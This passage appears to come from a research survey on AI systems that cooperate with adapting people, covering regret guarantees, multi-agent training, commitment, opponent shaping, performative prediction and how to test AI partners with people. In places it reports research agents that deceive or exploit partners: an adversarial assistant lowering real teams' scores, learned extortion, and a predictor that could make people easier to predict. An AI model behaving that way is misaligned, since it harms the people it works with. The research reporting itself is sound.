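*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies games with changing states, as in Overcooked. It uses *policy regret*, which resembles adaptive regret but sums the losses over a fixed number of episodes. If the partner remembers everything, this sum can grow in proportion to the number of episodes, so the AI may never improve.

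A learner can do much better with partners who meet three conditions. The partner remembers only the AI's last $m$ policies, always responds to the same policies in the same way, and responds the same way to different policies in any situation where those policies act the same. Without the last condition, the AI might have to try every policy separately. With two actions, ten states and ten steps, there are $2^{100}$ policies. With all three conditions, total regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so playing four times as many episodes halves the average regret per episode.

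For partners who remember more than one policy, the algorithm repeats each policy it tests for $m-1$ episodes before recording results, so that the partner's memory contains only that policy. This requires the AI to know an upper limit for $m$. The model also assumes that partners respond to the AI's policy itself, although a person sees only the AI's actions. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) applies the same measure to partners with bounded memory in games where the players can't observe the full state.

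Liu and colleagues show that a partner's short memory is not enough if they remember moves rather than whole policies. A partner who remembers only the last round can make the effect of the opening move permanent by repeating their own last action. In the paper's example, the AI's first move decides whether the partner will always cooperate or always defect, and the AI can't know in advance which move leads to cooperation.

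One of their conditions therefore requires the influence of older events to fade exponentially. If two histories agree on the last $L$ rounds, the ratio between the partner's probabilities of taking any given action after each of them must lie between

$$1-\gamma^{L+1} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{1-\gamma^{L+1}}$$

for some $\gamma$ below 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.1 and the last two rounds are the same, everything earlier can change the probability by only about 0.1%. This is a demanding condition. Even tit-for-tat fails it, because a single defection reduces its chance of cooperating from 100% to zero.

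Another of their algorithms has requirements that people are more likely to meet. The partner must have a limited memory, change policy slowly, and always have at least a small probability of taking each action. The occasional random move stops the partner from carrying information forward indefinitely. Tit-for-tat with a few random mistakes would qualify. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) had already given regret bounds for an AI whose human partner changes policy slowly.

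### Guarantees based on what people already do

Another approach starts from the fact that people can usually cooperate with each other. Loftin and colleagues (2023) call a group *socially intelligent* if each member learns to respond well to any partner and any two members cooperate efficiently. But an outsider can still fail to cooperate with such a group, because its members might open with a "secret code" of moves and stop cooperating with anyone who doesn't know it.

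*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) therefore lets the AI study recordings of members of the population playing together. The AI imitates them for the first few rounds, long enough to get past any code and find out what the partner wants. It then commits to one way of playing for the rest of the game. Partners with low external regret will learn to reply well to it, so the AI can choose a way of playing that leads them to a good outcome. This is steering, with success measured by the partner's payoff instead of the AI's.

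The AI needs far fewer recordings than it would to imitate people for the whole game, but the number still rises steeply with the number of rounds it imitates. With two actions per player, the bound on the number of recordings includes a factor of about 4,000 for five rounds of imitation and over four trillion for 20. The guarantee also assumes that people keep their external regret low with any partner. Someone who used fictitious play might not do so, but would still adapt to a partner with a fixed policy if the game lasted long enough.

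*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes a more practical agent. It groups its training partners' strategies and gives each group a weight, which it updates according to how well that group predicts the current partner's moves. The method allows for a partner who changes strategy several times in one game. If the partner uses an unfamiliar strategy, the agent should do no worse than if it played the best response to the most similar strategy from training. The method helps the agent follow a partner's changes, but doesn't help it bring about useful ones.

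The guarantees can cover both players if the person also follows a suitable algorithm. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated assistance game in which the person's goal can change every round and the assistant sees only her action. Her algorithm rarely changes policy, and the assistant's adapts quickly when it does. Together they approach at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best pair of fixed policies would have earned. The total shortfall from that level grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, so playing 16 times as many rounds halves the average shortfall per round. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless the complexity classes RP and NP are the same.

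Real users won't follow such an algorithm exactly. The result also requires the whole sequence of goals to be fixed before the first round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what the pair can learn if the goals depend on earlier rounds, so their guarantee doesn't cover an assistant that changes what its user wants.

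## Which of these settings need multi-agent reinforcement learning

A person responds to the AI she works with, so it is tempting to conclude that developers should build such systems with multi-agent reinforcement learning. That conclusion bundles together three separate claims:

- The situation is a game, since the result depends on what both the AI and the person choose.
- Training should include two or more agents that learn.
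- The AI should aim for a solution from game theory. One such solution is an *equilibrium*, a set of policies from which no player gains by switching alone. Another is a policy that the AI commits to before the person chooses hers.

The claim about games is the easiest to accept. Two cooks, two drivers at a merge, and a user with an assistant all fit the description. The claim also has practical consequences, which Garrido-Merchán illustrates with a fleet of warehouse robots. If a central scheduler has all the information and controls every move, the fleet is in effect one decision-maker, and ordinary RL is enough. If the network fails and each robot has to act on its own sensors, the robots must also coordinate on one of several good plans. Cooperation with a person always resembles this second case, because no scheduler can control a person's moves.

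Describing the problem as a game doesn't settle how to train the AI, though.

### The case for training only one agent

If the partner's behavior is fixed, the AI faces a single-agent problem. Garrido-Merchán shows that this also holds for a partner with limited memory, if the developer adds the contents of that memory to the state. If the AI can't observe the memory, the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The problem still has only one agent when the person changes her behavior, as long as the rule by which she changes it stays the same.

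In the A/B game, the state needs only a counter and the number of rounds left. Let $c$ be the number of As the AI has just played in a row, and let $V_n(c)$ be the most it can still earn with $n$ rounds left. Until the counter reaches $k$,

$$V_n(c) = \max\{\,V_{n-1}(c+1),\; 2 + V_{n-1}(0)\,\}$$

Playing A earns nothing now and raises the counter, while playing B earns 2 and resets the counter. Once the counter reaches $k$, playing A earns 4 in every remaining round. With $k=3$ and ten rounds, there are only 40 combinations of counter and rounds left. Working backwards from the last round gives 28 points, the same answer as before.

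RL could find this policy by training with a simulated person who never learns anything new. If the program chose letters at random early in training, then in about a quarter of ten-round games it would play A four times in a row and receive the 4-point reward. The counter then lets it credit the earlier As for that reward.

Garrido-Merchán does a similar calculation for tit-for-tat, in a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The state is the AI's own last move, because the partner is about to copy it. If each round counts 0.6 times as much as the one before, the best policy is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which gives a discounted total of 7.81, compared with 7.5 for always cooperating. If each round counts 0.8 times as much, always cooperating is best. Single-agent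 RL can therefore handle a partner who retaliates, but it may learn to take advantage of her.

The drone coach, the group planners, the house-building assistant and the table-carrying robot all succeeded with people using this approach, which treats the person's responses as part of the environment. Even NestRL's final agent trained with frozen partners. The approach can also be used against people. In *Learning to Lie (2025)*, an adversarial assistant that used a model fitted to people's responses significantly lowered real teams' scores, while one that used a hand-built cognitive model did not.

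The strongest argument against multi-agent training is that another learning program isn't a person. When Koster and colleagues replaced simulated players trained to imitate people with ones that learned to maximize their own earnings, the resulting rule for sharing money was less popular with real players.

Agents that learn together can also settle on a poor joint strategy. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two agents share a reward of 10, 6 or 4 if they both choose the first, second or third action. They lose 20 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and any other mismatch earns nothing. Early in training, when the partner still chooses at random, the three actions earn an average of −3.3, −4.7 and 1.3. Both agents therefore learn to choose the third action and get 4 instead of 10.

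### When one simulated person is not enough

The single-agent approach depends on knowing the rule by which the person changes. If the developer doesn't know it, the AI can consider several possible rules, as the table-carrying robot did with different levels of adaptability. According to Garrido-Merchán, this method is exact if the true rule is among them and gets gradually worse if it isn't. It fails badly if the partner is also learning in a way the model leaves out.

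If the recordings don't include people's responses to the new policy, no algorithm can recover those responses from them. Multi-agent training can generate responses, but only from software. To find out how people would respond, a developer has to try the policy with people.

Multi-agent training is more useful when there are several conventions. A developer can use separate self-play runs to create a varied pool of partners, then train only the final agent with that pool, as in Fictitious Co-Play.

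The hardest case is a person who reasons about the AI. Her choice depends on what she expects the AI to do, and therefore on the policy the developer is still training. A pedestrian who learns that a new car always yields will stop behaving like the pedestrians in the recordings. Nested training handles this by limiting how many levels deep the partners reason.

An experiment suggests that learning partners matter most when interests conflict. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games with another learning agent and half with simple programs, whose chance of cooperating depended only on the last round. The researchers didn't tell the agents which kind of partner they had. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other, but they learned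 to defect if they trained only with another learner or if the researchers identified the partner at the start.

Weis and colleagues explain this by separating the stages. An agent trained only with the simple programs learned to work out its partner's policy during a game and adapt to it. When they froze this adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned *extortion*, getting its partner to cooperate while taking an unfair share of the reward. But when two extorting agents trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

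This experiment is the best evidence here for training with a partner that keeps learning. Single-agent RL found a policy that exploited the frozen partner. But the experiment used no human players, and people might stop cooperating with an extorting agent sooner than the frozen partner did.

### Equilibria and commitments

Reaching an equilibrium is a weak goal for an AI that works with people. Even the A/B game has two equilibria, and one has twice the payoff of the other. Repeated games have far more. If the players are patient enough, an equilibrium can produce almost any feasible combination of payoffs in which each player gets more than the minimum the other could force on them. The person also has no particular reason to play her part in the equilibrium the AI found during training.

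A commitment gives the person something definite to respond to. In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits to a policy, and a follower observes it and plays a best response. The table adapts an example from Garrido-Merchán, with the AI as leader and its points first:

| | Person plays X | Person plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays X** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **AI plays Y** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The person wants to match the AI. The AI earns one point more by playing X than by playing Y, whatever the person does. So if they choose at the same time, the AI plays X, the person matches it, and the AI earns 2 points.

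If the AI instead commits to Y, the person plays Y too and the AI earns 3. It can do better still by committing to play X with probability $p$. The person then expects $p$ points from X and $1-p$ from Y, so she plays Y as long as $p$ is below one half. The AI earns

$$4p + 3(1-p) = 3 + p$$

which approaches 3.5 as $p$ approaches one half. Garrido-Merchán writes that a leader who can't randomize gains nothing from commitment, but with these payoffs, committing to Y already gains 1 of the possible 1.5 points.

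The leader's best commitment isn't necessarily good for the follower. The person earns 1 point when both choose at the same time or when the AI commits to Y, but only about half a point when the AI randomizes.

All of this requires the person to observe the AI's policy. If she can't, the AI could promise to play Y and then play X, which earns it 4 points if she believes the promise. She therefore has no reason to believe it, and the AI is back to 2 points. She could check the promise by counting how often the AI plays X, but she would need about 400 rounds to distinguish an AI that plays X 45% of the time from one that plays it half the time, using a margin of two standard errors.

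Commitment is therefore more practical when the policy is simple and the person knows it. Koster and colleagues' rule for sharing the pool met both conditions, as does a stated promise to play tit-for-tat, which a partner can check within a few rounds. Sadigh and colleagues' merging car also plans as a leader, although the human driver sees only its movements. Treating the car as committed is a reasonable approximation for the next few moments, because moving in front of the driver is hard to undo.

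### Shaping what a partner learns

Opponent shaping aims at a partner's learning, not just at her next choice. The best-known method is LOLA, from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Suppose the numbers $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ determine two agents' policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ are their expected total rewards. An ordinary learner changes $\theta_1$ in the direction that increases $V_1$, assuming that $\theta_2$ stays the same. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase the reward it will earn after the partner's next update, which adds a second term:

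$$\Delta\theta_1 = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \delta\eta\,\left(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\right)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$$

Here $\delta$ and $\eta$ are the sizes of the two agents' learning steps. The factor $\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$ measures how much the first agent would gain from a change in the partner's policy. The last factor measures how the first agent's policy affects the direction of the partner's learning.

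For example, suppose a partner does the AI a favor with probability $y$, and the AI returns each favor with probability $x$. The giver of a favor loses 1 point and the receiver gains 3, so the AI expects $y(3-x)$ points and the partner expects $y(3x-1)$. Start with $x$ and $y$ both at 0.5. An ordinary learner considers only the points it loses by returning favors, so its gradient for $x$ is −0.5 and it returns fewer. With $\eta = 0.1$, LOLA's extra term adds $0.1 \times (3-0.5) \times 3 = 0.75$, which accounts for how returning favors teaches the partner to do more of them. The total is +0.25, so the AI returns more favors.

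In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues found that two ordinary learners usually ended up defecting, while two LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat. But LOLA needs to know the partner's policy or estimate it from behavior, and it assumes the partner is an ordinary learner. *COLA (2022)* points out that this assumption is wrong when the partner is another kind of learner, such as a second LOLA agent. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games (2018)* shows that LOLA can leave both agents worse off, because each pushes ahead, expecting the other to give way.

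Newer methods avoid these calculations by letting the shaping agent watch its partner learn. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested this with two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. In one of the games, a stag hunt, two players earn 4 points each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 3. Hunting stag is therefore better only if the partner is more than 50% likely to do the same.

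When both models learned in the ordinary way, nine out of ten runs settled on hare, and each player averaged 1.30 points per round. The researchers then made one model a shaper. Its partner still updated its policy every 20 rounds, but the shaper updated only every 100, using its total reward over those 100 rounds. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes. With this setup, it could learn from how its play affected the partner's later updates. Each player then averaged 3.96 points per round.

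The same method made a partner worse off in the prisoner's dilemma. The shaper averaged 3.96 points and its partner 0.10, whereas two ordinary learners had earned 1 each. When Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, every run ended in cooperation and the partner averaged 2.86. The outcome depended on the shaper's goal, as it did with Dezfouli and colleagues' agents.

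Both models learn in these experiments, but Garcia Segura and colleagues describe the shaper's task as a POMDP, a single-agent problem in which the partner's learning is part of the environment. Shaping therefore needs a partner that learns, but not necessarily a multi-agent algorithm for the shaper. A developer who wanted to shape a person's learning this way would need a simulated partner that learns as people do. A small language model that updates its weights every 20 rounds probably doesn't learn enough like a person to fill that role.

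### Retraining on behavior that the system has changed

Developers who can't simulate how people will change can release a system, record what people do with it, and retrain. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies where this process leads. A prediction is *performative* if it changes what it predicts. For example, a navigation app recommends the fastest road, and so many drivers take it that it becomes congested (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026).

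Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell$ be its error. A model is *stable* if retraining on the data it produces would return the same model. It is *optimal* if no other model would have a lower error on the data that the other model would itself produce:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

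Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Before each flip, a visible sign shows which side is more likely, and each side is favored half the time. The model predicts a probability of $0.5+\theta$ for the favored side, and the true probability is $0.5+\mu+\varepsilon\theta$, so a bolder prediction makes the favored side more likely. With $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ both at 0.2, repeated retraining moves the model from $\theta=0$ to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and it settles at 0.25. The optimal value is about 0.33. At that value the model slightly overstates the favored side's probability, but its average error is lower because it makes the coin more predictable. A system that optimizes its predictions of people could likewise reduce its error by making them easier to predict.

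In the A/B game, repeated retraining can get stuck in the same way. An AI that always plays B keeps producing records like the ones it learned from, so retraining on them doesn't change its strategy, even though that strategy isn't optimal in a ten-round game. Collecting new games and retraining, as Carroll and colleagues proposed for Overcooked, would not help here unless some version of the AI tried A for long enough.

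Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when the error function has a suitable shape and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. Under similar conditions, stable models are also close to optimal. *Performative Prediction (2023)*, a survey with the same main title, describes a similar convergence result for RL, where the deployed policy changes how the environment behaves. The A/B person doesn't meet such conditions, because one more A can change all her later moves. The original theory also assumes that releasing the same model twice produces the same data, but people who remember earlier versions may react differently the second time.

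In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) gave 1,408 participants ten puzzles each. In each puzzle, participants had to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack, with suggestions from models of varying quality. If people improve on a model's suggestions, a new model trained on their answers makes better suggestions, and retraining stops helping when people no longer improve on them. From the participants' answers, the researchers estimated that repeated retraining would level off at about 92% of the best possible value.

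People could have done better by always submitting the more valuable of their own answer and the model's, but they sometimes submitted a worse one. Paying them for performance made no detectable difference. The 92% is a projection, because Sühr and colleagues did not take the same people through repeated rounds of retraining. The researchers could calculate the correct answer to every puzzle. A company that trains a model on doctors' diagnoses often can't do the same, so it may not know whether the model and the doctors are getting better or worse together.

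### The settings compared

Multi-agent training has contributed most where there are many arbitrary conventions and few human recordings, as in Hanabi. In Overcooked, it has mainly supplied training partners for a final agent, which was then the only one learning. In the table, "No" means that a method with only one learning or planning agent worked in that setting, though multi-agent training could still be useful there.

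| Setting | Interests | Conventions | How fast people adapt | What simulates the person | Method | Multi-agent training needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked with a stranger | Shared | Several | Within a game | Clones or pools of trained agents | RL with frozen partners; self-play across kitchens | Mainly to make partners |
| Overcooked, steering to a better recipe | Shared | A few | Within a game | Recorded play | Offline RL | No |
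| Three equal salads | Shared | Three | Possibly within five episodes | Trained cooks that adapt | Nested training | Helped, but GPT-6.1 also led well without it |
| Hanabi | Shared | Very many | Over several games; little studied | Clones, or nobody | Off-belief learning; best response to a clone | Yes with few recordings, no with many |
| Merging cars | Mixed | A few | At once; repeated meetings untested | Reward function fitted to driving | Planning around a best response | No for one meeting |
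| Carrying a table | Shared | Two | After a few disagreements | Short-memory model | POMDP planning | No |
| Drone coaching | Shared | Not central | Over about 40 minutes | Learner with a skill level | Single-agent RL | No |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Mixed | Several | Within a few rounds | Nobody | S# with messages; GPT-5.2 with chat | No |
| Groups with a planner | Mixed | Several | Over 10 to 40 rounds | Players fitted to recordings | Single-agent RL | No; self-interested learners gave a less popular rule |
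| AI assistants | Meant to be shared | Many | Over many conversations; little studied | Language models or fitted human models | RL with simulated users | No for single tasks; long-term use untested |

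## How to evaluate an AI partner while the person is still learning

To choose between these training methods, a developer has to compare the agents they produce, usually by having people play a short game with each. In Kang and colleagues' study, for example, each participant played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven kinds of agent in each of five kitchens, so they had at most a minute to get used to one kind of agent in a given kitchen.

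The score in such a game depends on how well the AI plays, how well the person plays, and how far each has adjusted to the other. An agent could score higher because it is more skilled or because people find it easier to get used to. The length of the test can also change which agent scores higher. In the A/B game, always playing B scored higher over five rounds, but leading the person to A scored higher over ten.

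### A fixed route that people learned quickly

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, tested their Overcooked agent, COLE, with 130 students. In each of the five kitchens, a student played one minute with COLE and one minute with a rival agent.

COLE did better than its rivals in three kitchens, but an agent trained with MEP did slightly better in Coordination Ring. Recordings of the games showed that the MEP agent always went round the loop counterclockwise, so people could easily plan their own route to fit. COLE changed its route to fit the situation, which caused more conflicts. People also rated the MEP agent slightly higher for teamwork, contribution and how well they understood its intentions. Li and colleagues consider these ratings misleading, because the people had done the adjusting. The MEP agent scored lower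 with simulated partners that were less able to adjust.

Li and colleagues had a reason to explain away a rival's win, and they inferred its cause from recordings without testing it. A partner that people can learn in under a minute is also useful. But a developer who credited the score to the agent's skill alone would wrongly expect it to do as well with someone too distracted to adjust.

### Changes that the team score can hide

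In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) had 23 people each play 20 episodes in Cramped Room with an AI cook whose policy never changed. Another 18 pairs of people played 20 episodes together. The human pairs delivered more soup over the episodes, while the human-AI teams showed no significant change.

The people in those teams did change, though. They delivered a growing share of the soups themselves, and seemed to prefer this to filling the pot. Since the AI's policy was fixed, the shift must have started with the people. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people kept improving, but that the improvement wasn't visible in the score because the AI could do most of the work alone. This can't be the whole explanation, because two copies of the AI delivered about 7.5 soups per episode, substantially more than the mixed teams, so those teams still had room to improve.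 People may have been moving towards the job they liked rather than the one that would have helped most. McDonald and Gonzalez present the study as a demonstration of their software, and they recruited the two groups separately.

Even the ranking of two agents can change over several weeks. In *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 17 teams of students worked with an AI teammate in weekly chat sessions. The AI questioned quick agreement in nine teams and encouraged quiet members to speak in the other eight. Students rated the encouraging AI less helpful in every session. But its teams' ratings of how well they combined ideas and dealt with disagreements started lower than the other teams' ratings and ended higher ($p = 0.015$).

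This is weak evidence that the encouraging AI was better for teams, because the study had only 48 students, the researchers tested the pattern on the same data in which they noticed it, and they measured students' impressions rather than their work. The teams that found the AI least helpful also improved most, so coping with an annoying teammate may have brought them together.

### Counting how often teammates rely on each other

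Another way to see what lies behind a score is to count how often one player's action makes the other's possible. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, describe each action by the facts that must be true before it and the facts it makes true. Two actions by different players are *interdependent* if

$$\mathrm{add}(a_j^{\,t}) \subseteq \mathrm{pre}(a_i^{\,t+k}), \qquad i \neq j$$

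Here $a_j^{\,t}$ is player $j$'s action at step $t$, and $\mathrm{add}$ is the set of facts that action makes true. The set $\mathrm{pre}$ contains the facts that must be true for player $i$ to take their action $k$ steps later.

Suppose one cook puts an onion on the counter at step 10, and the other picks it up at step 14. This counts as one interdependence because the first cook's action made the second's possible. It is *constructive* if the onion ends up in a soup the team delivers and the cooks don't just pass it back and forth. If each cook carries onions to the pot alone, the count is zero, even if the team makes just as much soup.

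In Counter Circuit, two copies of COLE earned 120 points, as did two copies of an agent trained with Hidden-utility Self-Play. But the COLE pair averaged 10.2 constructive interdependencies, while the other pair averaged 1.8.

The researchers then tested four kinds of agent with 31 people, after a pilot with five others. In Forced Coordination, where the cooks have to cooperate, teams with more constructive interdependencies tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.81). In Counter Circuit, where passing onions is optional, the correlation was only 0.19, and the agents failed to take up 70% to 98% of people's attempts to pass them something, compared with 37% to 41% in Forced Coordination.

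The strong correlation in Forced Coordination is partly built in, because every soup requires the cooks to hand things over. A low count in Counter Circuit isn't always a problem, since two cooks who work separately may do well. The ignored attempts are better evidence of a problem, because a person who puts down an onion for an AI that never takes it has wasted the effort. The measure also misses cooperation that doesn't involve passing things, such as people fitting their route around the MEP agent's.

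In preliminary experiments, Biswas and colleagues added the count to the training reward. The agents' counts rose, but their task scores stayed about the same. A developer who trains on the count would need a different measure to test the result.

### The same agent at two speeds

An agent's results with people can also depend on things other than its policy, such as how fast it acts. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, tested one Overcooked agent at two speeds. In the first study, it acted in every frame of the game. In the second, it acted more slowly, at intervals taken from people's play. After exclusions, 91 people played with the fast version, 85 with the slow one, and 124 with each other in 62 pairs, all for 20 episodes.

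The researchers compared the mixed teams with the better of the other two kinds of team:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{X_{HC}}{\max(X_H, X_C)}$$

$X_{HC}$ is the average number of soups a person and the AI delivered together, $X_H$ is the average for two people, and $X_C$ is the average for two copies of the AI. A value above 1 would mean that mixed teams did best. The value was 0.13 with the fast AI and 0.75 with the slow one.

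Slowing the AI also slows the pairs of AIs in the comparison, so the ratio of the mixed team's score to the AI pair's score can rise sharply even when the mixed team does no better. For example, if a mixed team delivers 6 soups at either speed, while two copies of the AI deliver 46 at full speed and 8 at human speed, the ratio rises from 0.13 to 0.75. Roessling and colleagues conclude that matching the speeds did not improve overall team performance.

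The change in how teams divided the work is more informative. With the fast AI, people did more than the AI at every job, but with the slow AI, they did more of the plating and delivering while it placed more of the onions. The researchers tested the two speeds in separate studies, so they didn't assign people to a speed at random. They point out that the AI had trained only with partners as fast as itself, so an agent trained with slower partners might cope better at full speed.

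### Feedback in 74 studies of human-AI decisions

People can adjust to an AI only if they can tell how well it is doing. A 2024 review of 74 studies found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalyzed those studies to see whether people had had a chance to learn (*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, 2025; published in a journal in autumn 2026).

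The typical study among the 74 had one session, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right, and the median number of decisions was 30. Only 10 studies gave people such feedback, and only three of those reported how people's use of the AI changed during the task.

The table compares how well teams did with how well their better member did alone. Differences are in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean the team did better, and brackets give 95% intervals.

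| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies where the AI explained its advice | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Human-AI teams tended to do better than the better of the two working alone when people got both feedback and explanations, but did clearly worse when people got only explanations. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check whether the AI was right.

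This comparison across studies is not a causal test. According to idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), none of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. The result for feedback with explanations comes from 24 comparisons in at most four studies, and its interval includes zero. The studies also mostly tested people who took advice on separate decisions, whereas two cooks sharing a kitchen both see immediately whether the soup gets made.

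The safest choice in an evaluation is to give people the feedback they would have in real use. Tests that give less feedback may underestimate what the team could learn to do, and those that give more may overestimate it.

### A protocol for comparing two agents

These results support a test with six parts.

| Part of the test | What it would detect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sessions with the same AI | Rankings that change as people get used to each agent | More payments, and people who drop out |
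| Learning curves for the person and the AI | Which of them adjusted, even if the team score stays flat | Recording every action and saving the AI's state |
| A control partner that the AI can't influence | Whether a gain comes from changing the partner or from playing better | A script and some computer time |
| Adaptive as well as fixed proxies | Agents that only follow, or that insist on leading | Training a second set of proxies |
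| Behavior after the AI is gone | Skills that people gained or lost | A few more minutes, plus a comparison group that never had the AI |
| People's own judgment | Agents that score well but that people would avoid | A few questions after each session |

Each person should play with only one agent, because someone who gets used to the first may bring those habits to the second. This takes more people than having everyone try both. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations, each group needs about $16/d^2$ people, which is 64 for a difference of 0.5 and 178 for 0.3. At the $3 base payment in the speed study, five sessions for two groups of 64 would cost $1,920 before bonuses. Ethics approval, recruitment and scheduling would add to that.

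The learning curves should track what each player does as well as the team score. If the AI also learns, the researchers can separate its contribution by resetting it. Let $V(a_i, h_j)$ be the score when the AI, as it was in session $i$, plays with the person as they are in session $j$. The change over five sessions is then

$$V(a_5,h_5)-V(a_1,h_1) = \underbrace{V(a_1,h_5)-V(a_1,h_1)}_{\text{person's change}} + \underbrace{V(a_5,h_5)-V(a_1,h_5)}_{\text{AI's change}}$$

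Suppose a team scores 100 in the first session and 160 in the fifth, and the practiced person scores 145 with the AI reset to its original state. The person's learning then accounts for 45 points of the gain and the AI's for 15. Some of the 45 may come from general practice at the game, and a round with an unfamiliar partner would help show how much. The split is approximate, because someone who has come to rely on the AI's later behavior may find the reset version confusing.

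The control partner can be as simple as Hong and colleagues' scripted cook, which picked up onions whatever the agent did. The proxies need to include both fixed and adaptive partners because Biswas and colleagues found in their NestRL experiments that an agent that does well with fixed partners can do badly with adaptive ones.

### Testing people after the AI is gone

A removal test can be short. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems with or without an AI assistant. In their second experiment (585 people after exclusions), they removed the assistant without warning before the last three problems. People who had used it solved 71% of these problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone ($p = 0.019$). The session took about 15 minutes, and paying all 667 people who started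 cost about $2,270.

The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. People chose how to use the AI, so this comparison doesn't show that asking for hints protected them.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm. After people lost access to the AI, those with less education did modestly better than similar people who had never had it. The follow-up questions were about the task they had just done with the AI, whereas Liu and colleagues set new problems. A removal test should therefore use the kind of task that people will later do alone. Neither result shows what people would remember a week later, and a delayed test would cost more because some people wouldn't return.

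The equivalent test for an agent that leads people to a better recipe is to pair each person with a new human partner and see whether the person still makes that recipe.

### Asking people what they prefer

People may not prefer the AI behavior that scores highest. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, had 116 people play Overcooked with three versions of the same AI. Players could tell the first version which jobs to favor, see but not change the second's settings, and neither see nor change the third's. Players found the version they controlled more effective and more enjoyable than the other two, even after the analysis adjusted for score. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to keep the AI to one kind of job, although other settings would have scored as well or better.

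The researchers also let people choose a version for their last round, and most chose the one they could control. This choice is a useful check on questionnaire answers because people have to play with the partner they pick. The questionnaire should ask separately whether the AI was helpful, predictable and pleasant to work with. Students in Nixon and colleagues' study gave the encouraging AI low marks for helpfulness even as they became happier with how their team worked.

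### Which parts to run first

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) recommends using simulated people for quick screening and real participants for the final evaluation. A developer could therefore start with the control partner and the proxies, then run the repeated sessions with only the most promising agents. Shared tools would lower the cost further. Dizdarević and colleagues already run a common set of human proxies for Hanabi that other teams can use. McDonald and Gonzalez's software lets people play with a trained agent in a web browser, but the software doesn't yet support chat, so it can't be used to test an assistant that people talk to.

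Simulated people are not yet accurate enough to replace the human sessions. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) compared language models with published data on when people rely on an AI's answers. Even the most accurate model was off by 8.3 percentage points in estimating how reliance differed between subjects.

As in Hanabi, screening with proxies can also reject an agent whose unusual habits people would learn quickly. It would be sensible to include at least one such agent in the human sessions, even if its proxy scores are poor.
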